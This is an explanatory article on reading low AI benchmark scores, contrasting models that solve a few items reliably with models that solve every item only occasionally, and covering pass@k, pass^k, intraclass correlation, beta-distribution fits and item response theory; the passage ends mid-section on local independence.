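# Per-item and per-attempt readings of a low AI success rate

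## Two ways to score 5 per cent

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Each task has a rule for judging the result right or wrong, and the published score is usually the percentage of tasks the system got right. A low score can be read in two ways. The per-item reading is that the system can do a few of the tasks reliably and the rest not at all, while the per-attempt reading is that it can do any of the tasks, but only occasionally.

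Three imaginary models make the difference concrete. Each takes a test of 100 items.

- Model A solves the same 5 items every time and never solves any of the other 95.
- Model B solves each of the 100 items on 5 per cent of its attempts, as though a twenty-sided die decided every try.
- Model C solves 10 of the items half the time and never solves the other 90.

All three models average 5 per cent. Each gets about five answers right in a single pass through the test, and a reader cannot tell from those answers which model produced them.

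### Items, attempts and runs

An *item* is one task or question in a test. An *attempt* is one independent try at an item, and a *run* is one pass through the whole test, with one attempt at each item. (Other writers say "task", "problem" or "instance" for an item, and "trial" or "sample" for an attempt.)

"Independent" means that the model starts each attempt with no notes or memory from earlier ones. Everything else that could change the odds stays fixed: the model, its instructions, its tools, and its budget of time and computation. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) defines success probabilities for such a fixed configuration, which includes the harness, the software that carries out the model's actions and returns the results to it.

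The budget is easy to overlook, but it can affect the score. When the AI developer Anthropic varied the computing resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of technical work at a computer's command line, scores under the most and least generous set-ups differed by 6 percentage points, more than the entire score of Model A, B or C. The budget also determines what counts as one attempt. If an agent may check its work and try up to ten times before handing in an answer, those tries count as a single attempt.

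Even under fixed conditions, the outcome can change from one attempt to the next. A language model draws each token (a word or part of one) at random from a weighted list of possibilities, so two attempts soon differ. Setting the "temperature" to zero should remove this randomness by making the model always take the most likely token, but rounding errors and the way servers batch requests reintroduce some of it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two attempts by one model at the same software repair, both at temperature zero. The first 93 tokens were identical, then the wording diverged slightly. One attempt went on to search a single file and the other a whole directory, and only the one that searched the directory produced a working repair.

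Some tests introduce randomness of their own. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of customer-service work, kept the customer's instructions and the database the same across attempts, but a second language model played the customer and worded the messages anew each time. Coping with that variation is part of the agent's task, so the variation counts as part of the attempt.

An item's *item success probability*, p, is the share of attempts at that item that a given model would get right in the long run. It depends on both the model and the item, much as a school assignment can be easy for one pupil and hard for another (Milletarì and Kundu's comparison). Within one test, p can range very widely. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) includes three short programming problems on which Codex, an early code-writing model from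 OpenAI, had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

The *aggregate success rate* is the average of p over all the items, or an estimate of that average from one or more runs. It need not equal p for any single item. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent succeeds with probability 0.2 on one kind of task, which it meets three-quarters of the time, and with probability 0.8 on another, which it meets the rest of the time. The average is 0.35, which is not the agent's success probability on either kind of task. Likewise, an aggregate rate of 5 per cent equals p for every item that Model B faces, but for no item that Model A or Model C faces.

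### At least one success, or nothing but successes

Two measures bring out what the average leaves out, and both need several attempts at each item. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so for one item

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The second, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the chance that all k attempts succeed:

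pass^k = p^k.

For a whole test, each measure is the average of these values over the items. When k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. Chen and colleagues took pass@k from earlier work by Kulal and colleagues (2019) and used it for computer code, where automatic tests can find the one working program among many failed attempts. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k because a customer service agent has to get it right with each customer.

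With ten attempts at each of Codex's three problems, the chance of at least one success is practically 100 per cent on the first, 84 per cent on the second and 5 per cent on the third. The chance that all ten succeed is 35 per cent on the first and negligible on the other two.

For Models A, B and C, ten attempts at every item give the following.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
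| Item success probabilities | 1 on 5 items, 0 on 95 | 0.05 on all 100 | 0.5 on 10 items, 0 on 90 |
| Aggregate success rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Expected items with at least one success in ten | 5 | 40.1 | 9.99 |
| Expected items with ten successes in ten | 5 | about 0.00000000001 | about 0.01 |

Model A's score stays at 5 items whether the standard is at least one success in ten attempts or ten successes in ten. Under the first standard, Model B goes from 5 items to about 40, because the chance of failing all ten attempts at an item is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of at least one success. Under the second, the chance that Model B solves even one item is about one in a hundred billion.

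Pass@10 must be calculated for each item first and then averaged. Putting the overall 5 per cent straight into the formula would give 40 per cent for all three models, which is right for B, four times too high for C and eight times too high for A. Milletarì and Kundu warn that this shortcut generally produces a different quantity.

In real tests p is unknown, so researchers estimate both measures from recorded attempts. If a model made n attempts at an item and c of them succeeded, the standard estimate of pass@k is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. For pass^k it is the share that contain only successes. For an item with 1 success in 20 attempts and k = 10, half of all groups include the successful attempt, so the estimate of pass@10 is 0.5, and the estimate of pass^10 is 0. (Putting the observed 5 per cent into 1 − (1 − p)^k would give 0.40, but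 Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased.) *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of 25 banking tasks, states that such figures forecast k fresh attempts only if the attempts are independent and the configuration stays the same.

### The two patterns as ends of a range

Model A shows the pure *per-item pattern*, solving a few items on nearly every attempt and the rest on almost none. Model B shows the pure *per-attempt pattern*, solving every item on a small share of attempts. Among all models with an aggregate success rate of 5 per cent, Model A has the lowest possible pass@10 and Model B the highest, and for pass^10 the order reverses. This is because a second success on the same item adds nothing to pass@k. Spreading the successes evenly over the items keeps these repeats to a minimum, while concentrating them on five items produces the most. Any model that averages 5 per cent on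 100 items can therefore be expected to solve between 5 and about 40 of them at least once in ten attempts.

Model C lies between A and B, though much nearer to A on this count. Most items are hopeless for it, as they are for A, but as with B, nobody can predict whether a given attempt will work. Many other intermediate patterns are possible. For example, a model might always solve a handful of items and occasionally solve many others, or its success probabilities might fall gradually across items from 0.6 to one in a million.

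Real models also fall between these two extremes. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task can be (in human working time) before an AI agent fails half the time. That could mean failing half of the tasks or half of the attempts at each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the answer is "somewhere in between": on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent using GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, always succeeded on about a third, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest. Models with similar averages can also fall at different points between the extremes. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), three models each pass 28 or 29 per cent of the tasks on a single attempt, but their pass^8 values are 18, 16 and 0 per cent.

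### What depends on the pattern

Retries do not help Model A, which solves five items on the first attempt and never solves the other 95. They do help Model B, but slowly: a first success on an item takes 20 attempts on average, and after 50 attempts at every item the model will have solved about 92 of the 100 at least once. Model C solves nearly all of its ten items within ten attempts and gains little after that. These gains are useful only if a person or an automatic check can recognise the successful attempts. Otherwise, the correct answers to Model B's 92 items are mixed in with thousands of wrong ones.

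A user who wants to hand over work for good has the opposite preference. Once they know which five items Model A can do, they can leave those to the model and do the others by hand. There is no such list for Model B. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* bases the choice of measure on this difference in use, with pass@k where one success is enough and pass^k where people expect the same good result every time. Pass^k is a severe standard even for strong agents, since a success rate of 75 per cent per attempt gives only a 42 per cent chance of three successes in a row. Anthropic also notes that by ten attempts pass@k is near 100 per cent and pass^k is near zero. That holds for middling probabilities, but for Model A the two measures are equal however many attempts it makes.

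*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, reports such a gap for the model Kimi K3, which has a pass@20 of 93.89 per cent and a pass^20 of 17.60 per cent. How much the gap matters depends on whether a person reviews the agent's output. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* distinguishes augmentation, where a reviewer can tolerate some failures, from automation, where nobody reviews the output and an unpredictable failure in one case out of ten is too many.

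However, consistency alone is a poor guide at low success rates. Princeton's score for it is (2p − 1)², which equals 1 when a model always succeeds or always fails on a task and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Model A gets 1 on every item, including the 95 it cannot do. Model B gets 0.81 on every item, almost entirely because it fails so regularly.

Forecasting is harder than either. To score 10 per cent, a successor to Model A has to solve five items that Model A never solved. A successor to Model B can reach the same score on the same items by succeeding in ten attempts per hundred instead of five. The second step looks smaller, and Model B may seem close to improving at everything, because it can already produce every solution and training only has to make those solutions more frequent.

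But a person who knows nothing about the subject and guesses on a multiple-choice test with 20 options per question also has p = 0.05 on every item, and that person is not close to mastering the subject. Model A's 95 zeros are also ambiguous, since they may reflect skills the model is far from having or skills it nearly has, and some may come from faults in the test. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, the most likely explanation is a broken task.

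A wide gap between pass@1 and pass@k shows that a model can produce solutions it does not produce consistently, and Milletarì and Kundu accept that as a reason to try further training. They add that pass@k describes repeated draws from the current model and does not predict or limit what the model will do after training. A forecaster therefore needs evidence as well as mathematics to judge whether a model that solves 5 per cent of items every time gives better grounds for expecting rapid improvement than one that solves every item on 5 per cent of attempts.

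## Why one attempt per item cannot tell the patterns apart

Bjarnason and colleagues point out that research papers, model releases and leaderboards usually report the share of tasks a model completes when it tries each one once. That share estimates the average of p, but it gives no information about how p varies from item to item, however many items the test has.

Suppose the test-makers draw 100 items at random from a very large pool, in which the patterns of Models A, B and C hold in the same proportions as before. On each item drawn, the chance of success is 0.05 × 1 for Model A, 1 × 0.05 for Model B and 0.1 × 0.5 for Model C, all of which equal 0.05. In general, the chance of success on a random item is the average of p over the pool, regardless of how p varies around that average.

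The draws and the attempts are independent, so the number of right answers follows the same binomial distribution for all three models, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 2.2. The probability of scoring exactly five is 18 per cent. A test of a million items would measure the 5 per cent success rate almost exactly, but the results would still fit A, B and C equally well. Only information from outside the scores could help distinguish the models, such as which items weaker models had solved.

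Evaluators have a decent reason to try each item only once. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for a fixed number of attempts, trying as many different items as possible gives the most precise estimate of the average. In its example of 400 attempts at tasks of very uneven difficulty, 4 attempts at each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68 per cent lower than 40 attempts at each of 10. By the same logic, one attempt at each of 400 tasks would be more precise still, but it is also the only design that hides the pattern completely.

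### What a second run adds

The remedy that needs the fewest extra attempts is to run the same model on the same items once more and count the items it solves both times. A model solves an item twice with probability p², so the expected overlap is the sum of p² over the items. This is 5 items for Model A, 100 × 0.0025 = 0.25 items for Model B, and 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 items for Model C.

An overlap of just two items would be evidence against Model B, which produces an overlap of two or more about 3 per cent of the time. The items that change between runs distinguish A from C. Model A solves the same set in both runs, while Model C does so in about one in a thousand pairs of runs. On average, the second run adds no newly solved items for A, 2.5 for C and 4.75 for B.

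The run totals also differ, but they are a weaker clue because measuring a standard deviation takes many runs, while two runs are enough to give an overlap. On a fixed set of 100 items, Model A scores 5 every time, while Model B's total has a standard deviation of 2.2 items and Model C's 1.6. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2, a coding model, ten times on 500 software repairs. It solved 63.5 per cent of them on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, the standard deviation would have been about 2.2 points. That suggests the tasks differed considerably for this model, although ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

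### The intraclass correlation

The average of p² also yields a single number for a model's place between A and B. Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and write μ for the average of p. The variance of one outcome at a random item is then μ(1 − μ), which is 0.0475 whenever μ is 0.05. This variance has two parts, one from differences between items and one from luck within an item:

variance of one outcome = between-item variance + within-item variance

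μ(1 − μ) = (average of p² − μ²) + average of p(1 − p)

The intraclass correlation is the share that comes from differences between items:

intraclass correlation = (average of p² − μ²) / (μ(1 − μ)).

It is also the ordinary correlation between the outcomes of two attempts at the same randomly chosen item. The figures for the three models follow.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
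| Average of p | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average of p² | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.025 |
| Between-item variance | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Within-item variance | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.025 |
| Intraclass correlation | 1 | 0 | 0.47 |

Mustahsan and colleagues borrowed the measure from psychology and medicine, where researchers use it to check whether repeated measurements of the same person agree. As they note, a low value can mean that the agent is erratic or that the tasks hardly differ in difficulty, so the same model can have different values on different tests.

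The split also determines how far repeated attempts can sharpen a score. Milletarì and Kundu treat the items as a random sample from a wider population of tasks and ask how precisely the average score estimates success over that population. For M items with N attempts at each,

variance of the average score = (between-item variance + within-item variance / N) / M.

Extra attempts shrink only the within-item part of the variance. With 100 items and one attempt at each, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points for all three models. With ten attempts at each item, it falls to 0.7 points for Model B and 1.6 for Model C, but stays at 2.2 for Model A because later attempts at an item always give the same result as the first.

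It is easy to understate the standard error by treating every attempt as a new item. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and made 20 attempts at each. Pooling the 400 outcomes gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, while grouping them by task gave 7.3. The average score was 48 per cent in both calculations.

### Two runs by GPT-5 Pro

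FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that can each take an expert weeks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, a setting of GPT-5 that uses a lot of computation, on 48 of them. The model solved six problems in each run and eight different problems in all, so it must have solved four both times.

If all 48 problems had been equally likely to be solved, two sets of six would have shared 6 × 6 / 48 = 0.75 problems on average, and four or more only about once in a thousand cases. The observed overlap of four is therefore strong evidence against the pure per-attempt pattern. The pure per-item pattern does not fit either, because each run included two successes that the other lacked. Taking 6/48 as the average of p and 4/48 as the average of p² gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.62, somewhat nearer to Model A than to Model B.

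That figure is rough, since one problem more or fewer in the overlap would change it by 0.19. The two runs also used different set-ups. Epoch AI typed the problems into the web app and graded the answers by hand for one run, and used the programming interface and its own evaluation software for the other. If some problems suited one set-up and some the other, the overlap would tend to be smaller than in two identical runs, so 0.62 may be too low.

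Prior access to the problems is another possible explanation for repeated success on the same ones, but it cannot account for most of GPT-5 Pro's successes. Five of the eight problems it solved were among the 20 that Epoch AI had held back from OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath and had access to the other 28 problems and their solutions.

### What further attempts add

Statisticians call the averages of p, p², p³ and so on the *moments* of the distribution of p. One attempt per item reveals the first moment and two attempts reveal the first two. With k attempts, the chance of exactly c successes on a random item is the average of

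(number of ways to choose c attempts out of k) × p^c × (1 − p)^(k − c).

Expanding p^c(1 − p)^(k − c) gives only powers of p from p^c to p^k, so the distribution of p affects the data only through its first k moments. Pass^k is the k-th moment, the average of p^k. Pass@k is one minus the average of (1 − p)^k, which combines the first k moments. For two attempts, pass@2 equals 2μ minus the average of p², so if the average score μ is known, pass@2 and pass^2 can each be calculated from the other.

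Ye and Bickel (2021), in *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint*, trace this limit to work by Henry Teicher in 1963. With m trials per unit, researchers can recover only the first m moments, even from an unlimited number of units. Peng, Stijven and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Wasserstein barycenter of one-dimensional distributions under sparse sampling*, encountered a version of this limit in HIV research, where some studies have fewer than ten viral sequences from each person. They prove that a bounded number of observations per person generally leaves their target undetermined unless the researcher assumes something about its form.

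The missing moments can matter a great deal. Suppose Model D solves 5 of the 100 items about 70 per cent of the time and each of the other 95 about 1.6 per cent of the time. It has exactly the same averages as Model C, 0.05 for p and 0.025 for p². Two attempts per item therefore cannot separate C from D, however many items are drawn from pools with those proportions. Yet there are 90 items that Model C can never solve and none that Model D can never solve. After 100 attempts at every item, C will have solved 10 items at least once and D about 80.

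A third attempt begins to separate C from D, since the expected number of items with three successes out of three is 1.25 for C and 1.74 for D. Two attempts were too few because, as *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) explains, their results supply only two independent frequencies, while a two-group pattern has three unknowns: a success probability for each group and the share of items in one of them. For K groups the minimum is 2K − 1 attempts per item, a rule that *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) attributes to Blischke (1964). The rule assumes a practically unlimited supply of items. On a test of 100 items, the difference between 1.25 and 1.74 would be too small to distinguish from noise.

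### Items with no success

Moments describe a whole set of items, but a reader may want to know whether p is zero or merely small for a single item that the AI keeps failing.

The chance of failing all m attempts, (1 − p)^m, drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 20 is nearly 3. So m failures in m attempts rule out only values of p above roughly 3/m, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. A hundred failures are consistent with any p up to 3 per cent, ten failures with any p up to 26 per cent (3/m is a little too high when m is small), and a single failure with any p up to 95 per cent.

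Milletarì and Kundu warn that the usual formula for the standard error returns exactly zero for an item with no successes. This zero results from putting an observed rate of zero into the formula and doesn't show that the model cannot do the item. The formula also returns zero when all m attempts succeed, although those successes show only that p is probably above 1 − 3/m.

Pooling items gives a tighter bound on their average success probability. Suppose a model fails 95 items in its first run, then makes ten fresh attempts at each and fails all 950. The average is then probably below 0.3 per cent, which is enough to reject Model B, although one item could still have a p of 20 per cent. The extra attempts have to be fresh because the evaluator picked the 95 items because the model failed them in the first run, and counting those failures would make the items look harder than they are.

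### The beta distribution

Researchers cannot in practice run enough attempts to determine the whole distribution of p, so they often assume a shape for it. They usually choose the beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable numbers, α and β. The height of the curve at p is proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1). The distribution has a mean of α/(α + β) and implies an intraclass correlation of 1/(α + β + 1).

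Changing α + β while keeping the mean at 0.05 moves the curve from one pattern to the other. When α + β is close to zero, nearly all items have a p near zero or one, as in Model A. At α = 0.05 and β = 0.95, the intraclass correlation is 0.5, with most items near zero, a few near one and a small number in between. At α = 1 and β = 19, the correlation is about 0.05, the curve falls smoothly from zero, and only about one item in twenty has a p above 0.15. As α + β grows very large, the curve narrows to a spike at 0.05, which is Model B.

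Two numbers thus cover the whole range, and two attempts per item on a long enough test can estimate both. But this assumes that the items' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, and other distributions can fit the same results. A beta distribution with α of about 0.08 and β of about 0.54 matches the totals and the overlap of GPT-5 Pro's two runs, and it implies that 100 such runs would solve about 18 of the 48 problems at least once. Nine problems with a success probability of two-thirds and 39 with none match the same totals and overlap, but in that case 100 runs would solve nine. A beta distribution cannot give a group of items a success probability of exactly zero, so it always predicts that enough attempts will eventually solve every item.

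Within those limits it is useful. In *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fit the curve to each item's counts of successes and attempts instead of its observed success rate, so an item with no successes counts as evidence of a small p, not as a p of zero. They checked their forecasts of pass@k against 10,000 recorded attempts per item and found them more accurate than those of earlier methods. They also aim each new attempt at the item with the fewest successes so far, because pass@k at large k depends almost entirely on the items with p near zero and hardly changes whether an easy item has a p of 0.25 or 0.75.

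*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) uses a blend of up to four beta curves, tested on 104 combinations of models and benchmarks. Five attempts per task were used to forecast pass^60 and the average height of the pass@k curve up to k = 60. The forecasts missed by 1.4 percentage points on a set of 3,600 science questions and by 5 to 7 points on mathematics contests of 30 to 53 problems. Using the observed rates directly gave errors of 13 to 15 points. On a contest with 30 problems, the forecasts' 95 per cent intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide.

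### How many attempts for which question

| Question | Attempts needed at each item |
|---|---|
| What is the average success rate? | 1, on as many items as possible |
| Is the pattern nearer to Model A or to Model B? | 2, on a test of about 100 items |
| If the items form two groups, what are their success probabilities? | At least 3, on a very large test |
| What are pass@k and pass^k, with no assumed shape? | k |
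| Is p below 5 per cent on one particular item? | About 60, if all fail |
| Is p below 1 per cent on one particular item? | About 300, if all fail |

Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that 8 to 16 attempts per question are enough to measure the intraclass correlation on easier questions, but that the hardest need at least 32. They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the 26 hardest questions of GAIA, a test of research and tool use, and its accuracy was 6.6 per cent. Their estimate of the intraclass correlation was 0.43 with two attempts per question and fell to 0.30 with 64.

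Some of that requirement comes from their formula. It treats the variance of the observed success rates as the between-item variance, but with few attempts those rates can differ by luck alone. For Model B with two attempts per item, the formula would give about 0.33, although the true value is 0. Subtracting the within-item variance divided by the number of attempts from the observed variance removes most of this error, and so does working from the overlap between runs. The remaining error is ordinary sampling noise, which a longer test reduces. For pass@k and pass^k, Tironi and colleagues recommend direct counting whenever there are at least k attempts at each item, and use the fitted curves only for larger k and for calculating error margins.

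## What item response theory means by a probability of success

A beta distribution summarises how one model's success probabilities vary over a test, but it does not identify the hard items or carry over to another model. Item response theory (IRT) models many test-takers and many items together. Psychologists and education researchers developed it for human examinations, and large school surveys such as PISA rely on it. In IRT, each test-taker has an *ability* and each item has a *difficulty*, both measured on the same scale, and the gap between them determines the probability of a right answer. AI researchers apply IRT with language models as the test-takers.

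The probability of success in item response theory looks just like p, the long-run share of successful attempts at an item. Psychologists were debating whether it really is p long before language models existed.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The simplest version is the one-parameter curve that the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960. With θ for the test-taker's ability and b for the item's difficulty,

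chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))),

where e is about 2.72. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. Two models and three items give the following chances.

| | Difficulty −1 | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with ability 1 | 88% | 50% | 5% |
| Model with ability 2 | 95% | 73% | 12% |

One more unit of ability multiplies the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 2.72 on every item. In *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, Rasch wrote the odds as a number for the person times a number for the item, and admitted that this assumption "may seem rather bold, possibly even artificial". With this assumption, 200 numbers are enough to calculate all 10,000 chances of success for 100 models and 100 items.

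Only the gaps between ability and difficulty matter, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave every probability of success the same. Researchers therefore have to choose a zero, which is usually the average ability of the population (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Item Response Theory*). This means a difficulty of 4 describes an item relative to a particular group of test-takers.

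The two-parameter curve, which Allan Birnbaum introduced in 1968, adds a number a for each item, its *discrimination*:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Discrimination sets how steeply the chance rises as ability passes the item's difficulty.

| Ability minus difficulty | a = 0.5 | a = 1 (as in Rasch) | a = 2 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 18% | 5% | 0.2% | practically 0 |
| −1 | 38% | 27% | 12% | practically 0 |
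| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% | practically 100% |
| 3 | 82% | 95% | 99.8% | practically 100% |

An item with a discrimination of zero has a flat curve, so stronger models do no better on it than weaker ones. Such items are common. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a discrimination of exactly zero for 39 of the 135 anatomy questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge.

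A third parameter accounts for guessing by giving the curve a floor above zero. With 20 options per question, a guesser can score 5 per cent even with an ability far below the difficulty of every item on the test. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits all three versions to language models' answers.

Without guessing, Model B corresponds to a test whose items all lie 2.94 units above the model's ability on the Rasch scale. No finite gap between ability and difficulty gives a chance of success of exactly 0 or 1, but Model A comes close if 5 items lie 7 units below its ability and the other 95 lie 7 units above, which gives chances of 99.9 and 0.1 per cent. The same equation can therefore produce both patterns, depending on how widely the item difficulties are spread. That spread also affects how fast the score rises with ability.

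### Two meanings of 30 per cent

An item's curve might give a 30 per cent chance of success at a certain ability. Holland (1990), in *On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models*, discusses two interpretations of such a probability. The *stochastic subject* view treats each test-taker's response as random, so anyone with that ability would succeed on 30 per cent of repeated attempts. On the *random sampling* view, the randomness comes from who happens to sit the test. Of all the people with that ability, 30 per cent would get the item right, and each of them might do so every time.

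Borsboom, in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, illustrates the difference with an imaginary John, whose level of intelligence gives him a 70 per cent chance of answering the item "2 + 2 = .." correctly. Under the first interpretation, John himself would sometimes answer correctly and sometimes not. Under the second, 70 per cent of people as intelligent as John get the item right, and the figure does not describe John's own chance.

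For AI models, these are the per-attempt and per-item readings. Suppose an item has a 30 per cent probability of success for each of 100 equally able models. If every model would solve it on 30 per cent of its attempts, about 30 succeed the first time and about 9 succeed twice in a row. If 30 of the models always solve it and 70 never do, the same 30 succeed both times.

The match is imperfect because a stochastic subject need not resemble Model B. On items far from its ability, its chance of success is close to 0 or 1. The two views differ over intermediate probabilities, and a test has few of those if its item difficulties are widely spread or its curves are steep.

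A researcher must assume *local homogeneity* to get from one view to the other. This is the assumption that the curve describing differences between people also describes each person's repeated attempts. Borsboom cites a 1993 proof by Ellis and Van den Wollenberg that local homogeneity does not follow from the theory's other assumptions, and he regards the link between the two views as "little more than an article of faith".

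Chen, Li and colleagues explain that researchers who take the first view estimate each person's ability as a fixed unknown, while those who take the second estimate how ability is distributed in a population. With enough people and items, the two methods give similar estimates. This is convenient in practice, but it means that researchers cannot tell from the estimates which view is right.

### The brainwashing thought experiment

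The stochastic subject view makes sense only if it means something to say what John would do over many attempts. In their 1968 textbook on mental testing, Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick explained what it could mean with a thought experiment from Paul Lazarsfeld (1959). An interviewer asks a Mr Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, erases his memory of the question, and asks him again. Mr Brown is not certain how he feels, so his answer varies. His probability of answering yes is the share of yes answers he gives over many rounds.

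The brainwashing makes the answers independent. Real people learn from a test, get tired and become familiar with the procedure, so a first attempt affects the odds of success on a second. Borsboom observes that the story neither supports nor refutes the theory. It gives "probability" a meaning that psychologists can use, even though nobody can carry out the procedure. For the same reason, local homogeneity cannot be tested in people.

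Giving a language model the same item many times is routine, since each independent attempt starts without memory of the earlier ones. Researchers can therefore test local homogeneity by picking several models of equal estimated ability, giving each 50 attempts at an item where the curve predicts a 30 per cent chance of success, and checking whether each succeeds about 15 times or whether some succeed every time and others never.

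The evaluator has to make sure that every attempt comes from the same model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to psychological research with language models, warns that a developer may update a model without announcing it, so attempts made weeks apart can come from different systems. It also describes the opposite mistake, in which researchers collect 1,000 responses from one model and analyse them as 1,000 independent participants. Repeated attempts measure one model's probability of success and give no information about how models differ.

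### Guttman's scale

Louis Guttman's scale, from the 1940s, has no chance in it at all. Each person passes every item up to a certain difficulty and fails every item beyond it, so the curve is a step:

chance of success = 0 if θ is below b, and 1 otherwise.

The two-parameter curve approaches this step as discrimination grows, and the column for a = 10 nearly matches it. Van der Linden, in *Binomial Test Models and Item Difficulty* (1979), connects the step to a theory of all-or-nothing learning, in which a student either knows an item or does not. He associates gradually rising curves with the idea that knowledge grows by degrees.

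A Guttman scale adds a rule to the per-item pattern, which is that a test-taker who solves an item also solves every easier one. A 100-item test has about 10^30 possible sets of right answers, and the scale allows only 101 of them, one for each possible score. Every model that scores 5 per cent must therefore solve the same five easiest items. Under the random sampling view, equally able models could each solve five items every time and have none in common.

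Results from a single run of two models are enough to refute the Guttman scale. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, compare a small model derived from Microsoft's Phi-3 with the much larger DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of reasoning tasks. The first got 3,253 right and the second 3,239. There were 2,158 questions that only one of the two got right, split almost evenly between them. On a Guttman scale, there would have been only 14, all solved by the higher-scoring model.

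That number by itself does not show that the models have different skills, because many mixtures of luck, unequal difficulty and differing skills could have produced it. If each model had had a 56 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, they would have disagreed on about 2,830 questions. The actual result lies between this pure-luck figure and the one a strict common order would give.

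### One response per model and item

Most applications of IRT to language models use this kind of data. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) collected the results of 102 models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of scores. The results for each benchmark formed a grid with a row for every model, a column for every item and a single 1 or 0 in each cell. They fitted two-parameter curves to each grid to estimate each model's ability and each item's difficulty and discrimination.

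With the item figures fixed, they could place a new model on the scale by giving it only the items that suit its level. The measure of how much an item contributes to an ability estimate, called Fisher information, is

information = a² × chance of success × (1 − chance of success),

which is highest when the chance is 50 per cent. An item on which a model has a 5 per cent chance contributes about a fifth as much as an equally discriminating one at 50 per cent. Ten items chosen in this way predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark with an average error of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for an earlier method that also used ten. The low-discrimination items were useful too, in that many of them turned out to have the wrong answer marked as correct.

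All of this works without anyone deciding what the fitted probabilities mean, and the grid could not settle that question. Suppose the theory is exactly right and the result in each cell comes from tossing a coin weighted according to the curve. The coins might be tossed again on every run, or somebody might have tossed them all years ago, with each model giving the same results ever since. The first grid has the same distribution in both cases, and so do the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that researchers estimate from it. Only a second run could distinguish the cases, because it would produce new tosses in the first and an exact copy of the grid in the second. Testing thousands of models once each would not provide that information.

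A good fit to the model doesn't establish what the probability means either. Borsboom recounts that Wood (1978) had people toss coins and recorded the tosses as answers to test items. The results fit the Rasch curve perfectly.

Putting a fitted probability into the formula for pass@k would therefore be a mistake. If a fitted value of 30 per cent reflects chance within the model, ten attempts have a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one success. If it reflects differences between models, ten attempts are no better than one, and the expected pass@10 is still 30 per cent.

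Some evaluations are known to belong to the second case. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues scored 18 models on 2,399 multiple-choice questions by taking the option each model rated most probable as its answer. Repeating this procedure gives the same result every time, apart from rounding errors, so each model's p is 0 or 1 on every question. An intermediate probability on a curve fitted to those results can therefore only describe differences between models.

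A model's option probabilities contain information that a single right-or-wrong mark leaves out. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* combines them with ordinary right-or-wrong results in one IRT fit. If a model gives the right option 30 per cent and a wrong one 40 per cent, p is 0.3 when the answer is drawn at random in those proportions and 0 when the evaluator always takes the most probable option. A setting in the evaluation software can therefore move the same model from one pattern towards the other. p can be read directly from the option probabilities only when the model answers straight away. If it reasons at length first, those probabilities depend on the reasoning in that attempt.

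### Items that suit one model and not another

On both the Rasch and the two-parameter curves, a model with higher ability has a higher chance of success on every item, and two models of equal ability have the same chance on each item. The theory also assumes *local independence*, which means that once a model's ability is known, its result on one item doesn't help predict its result on another.

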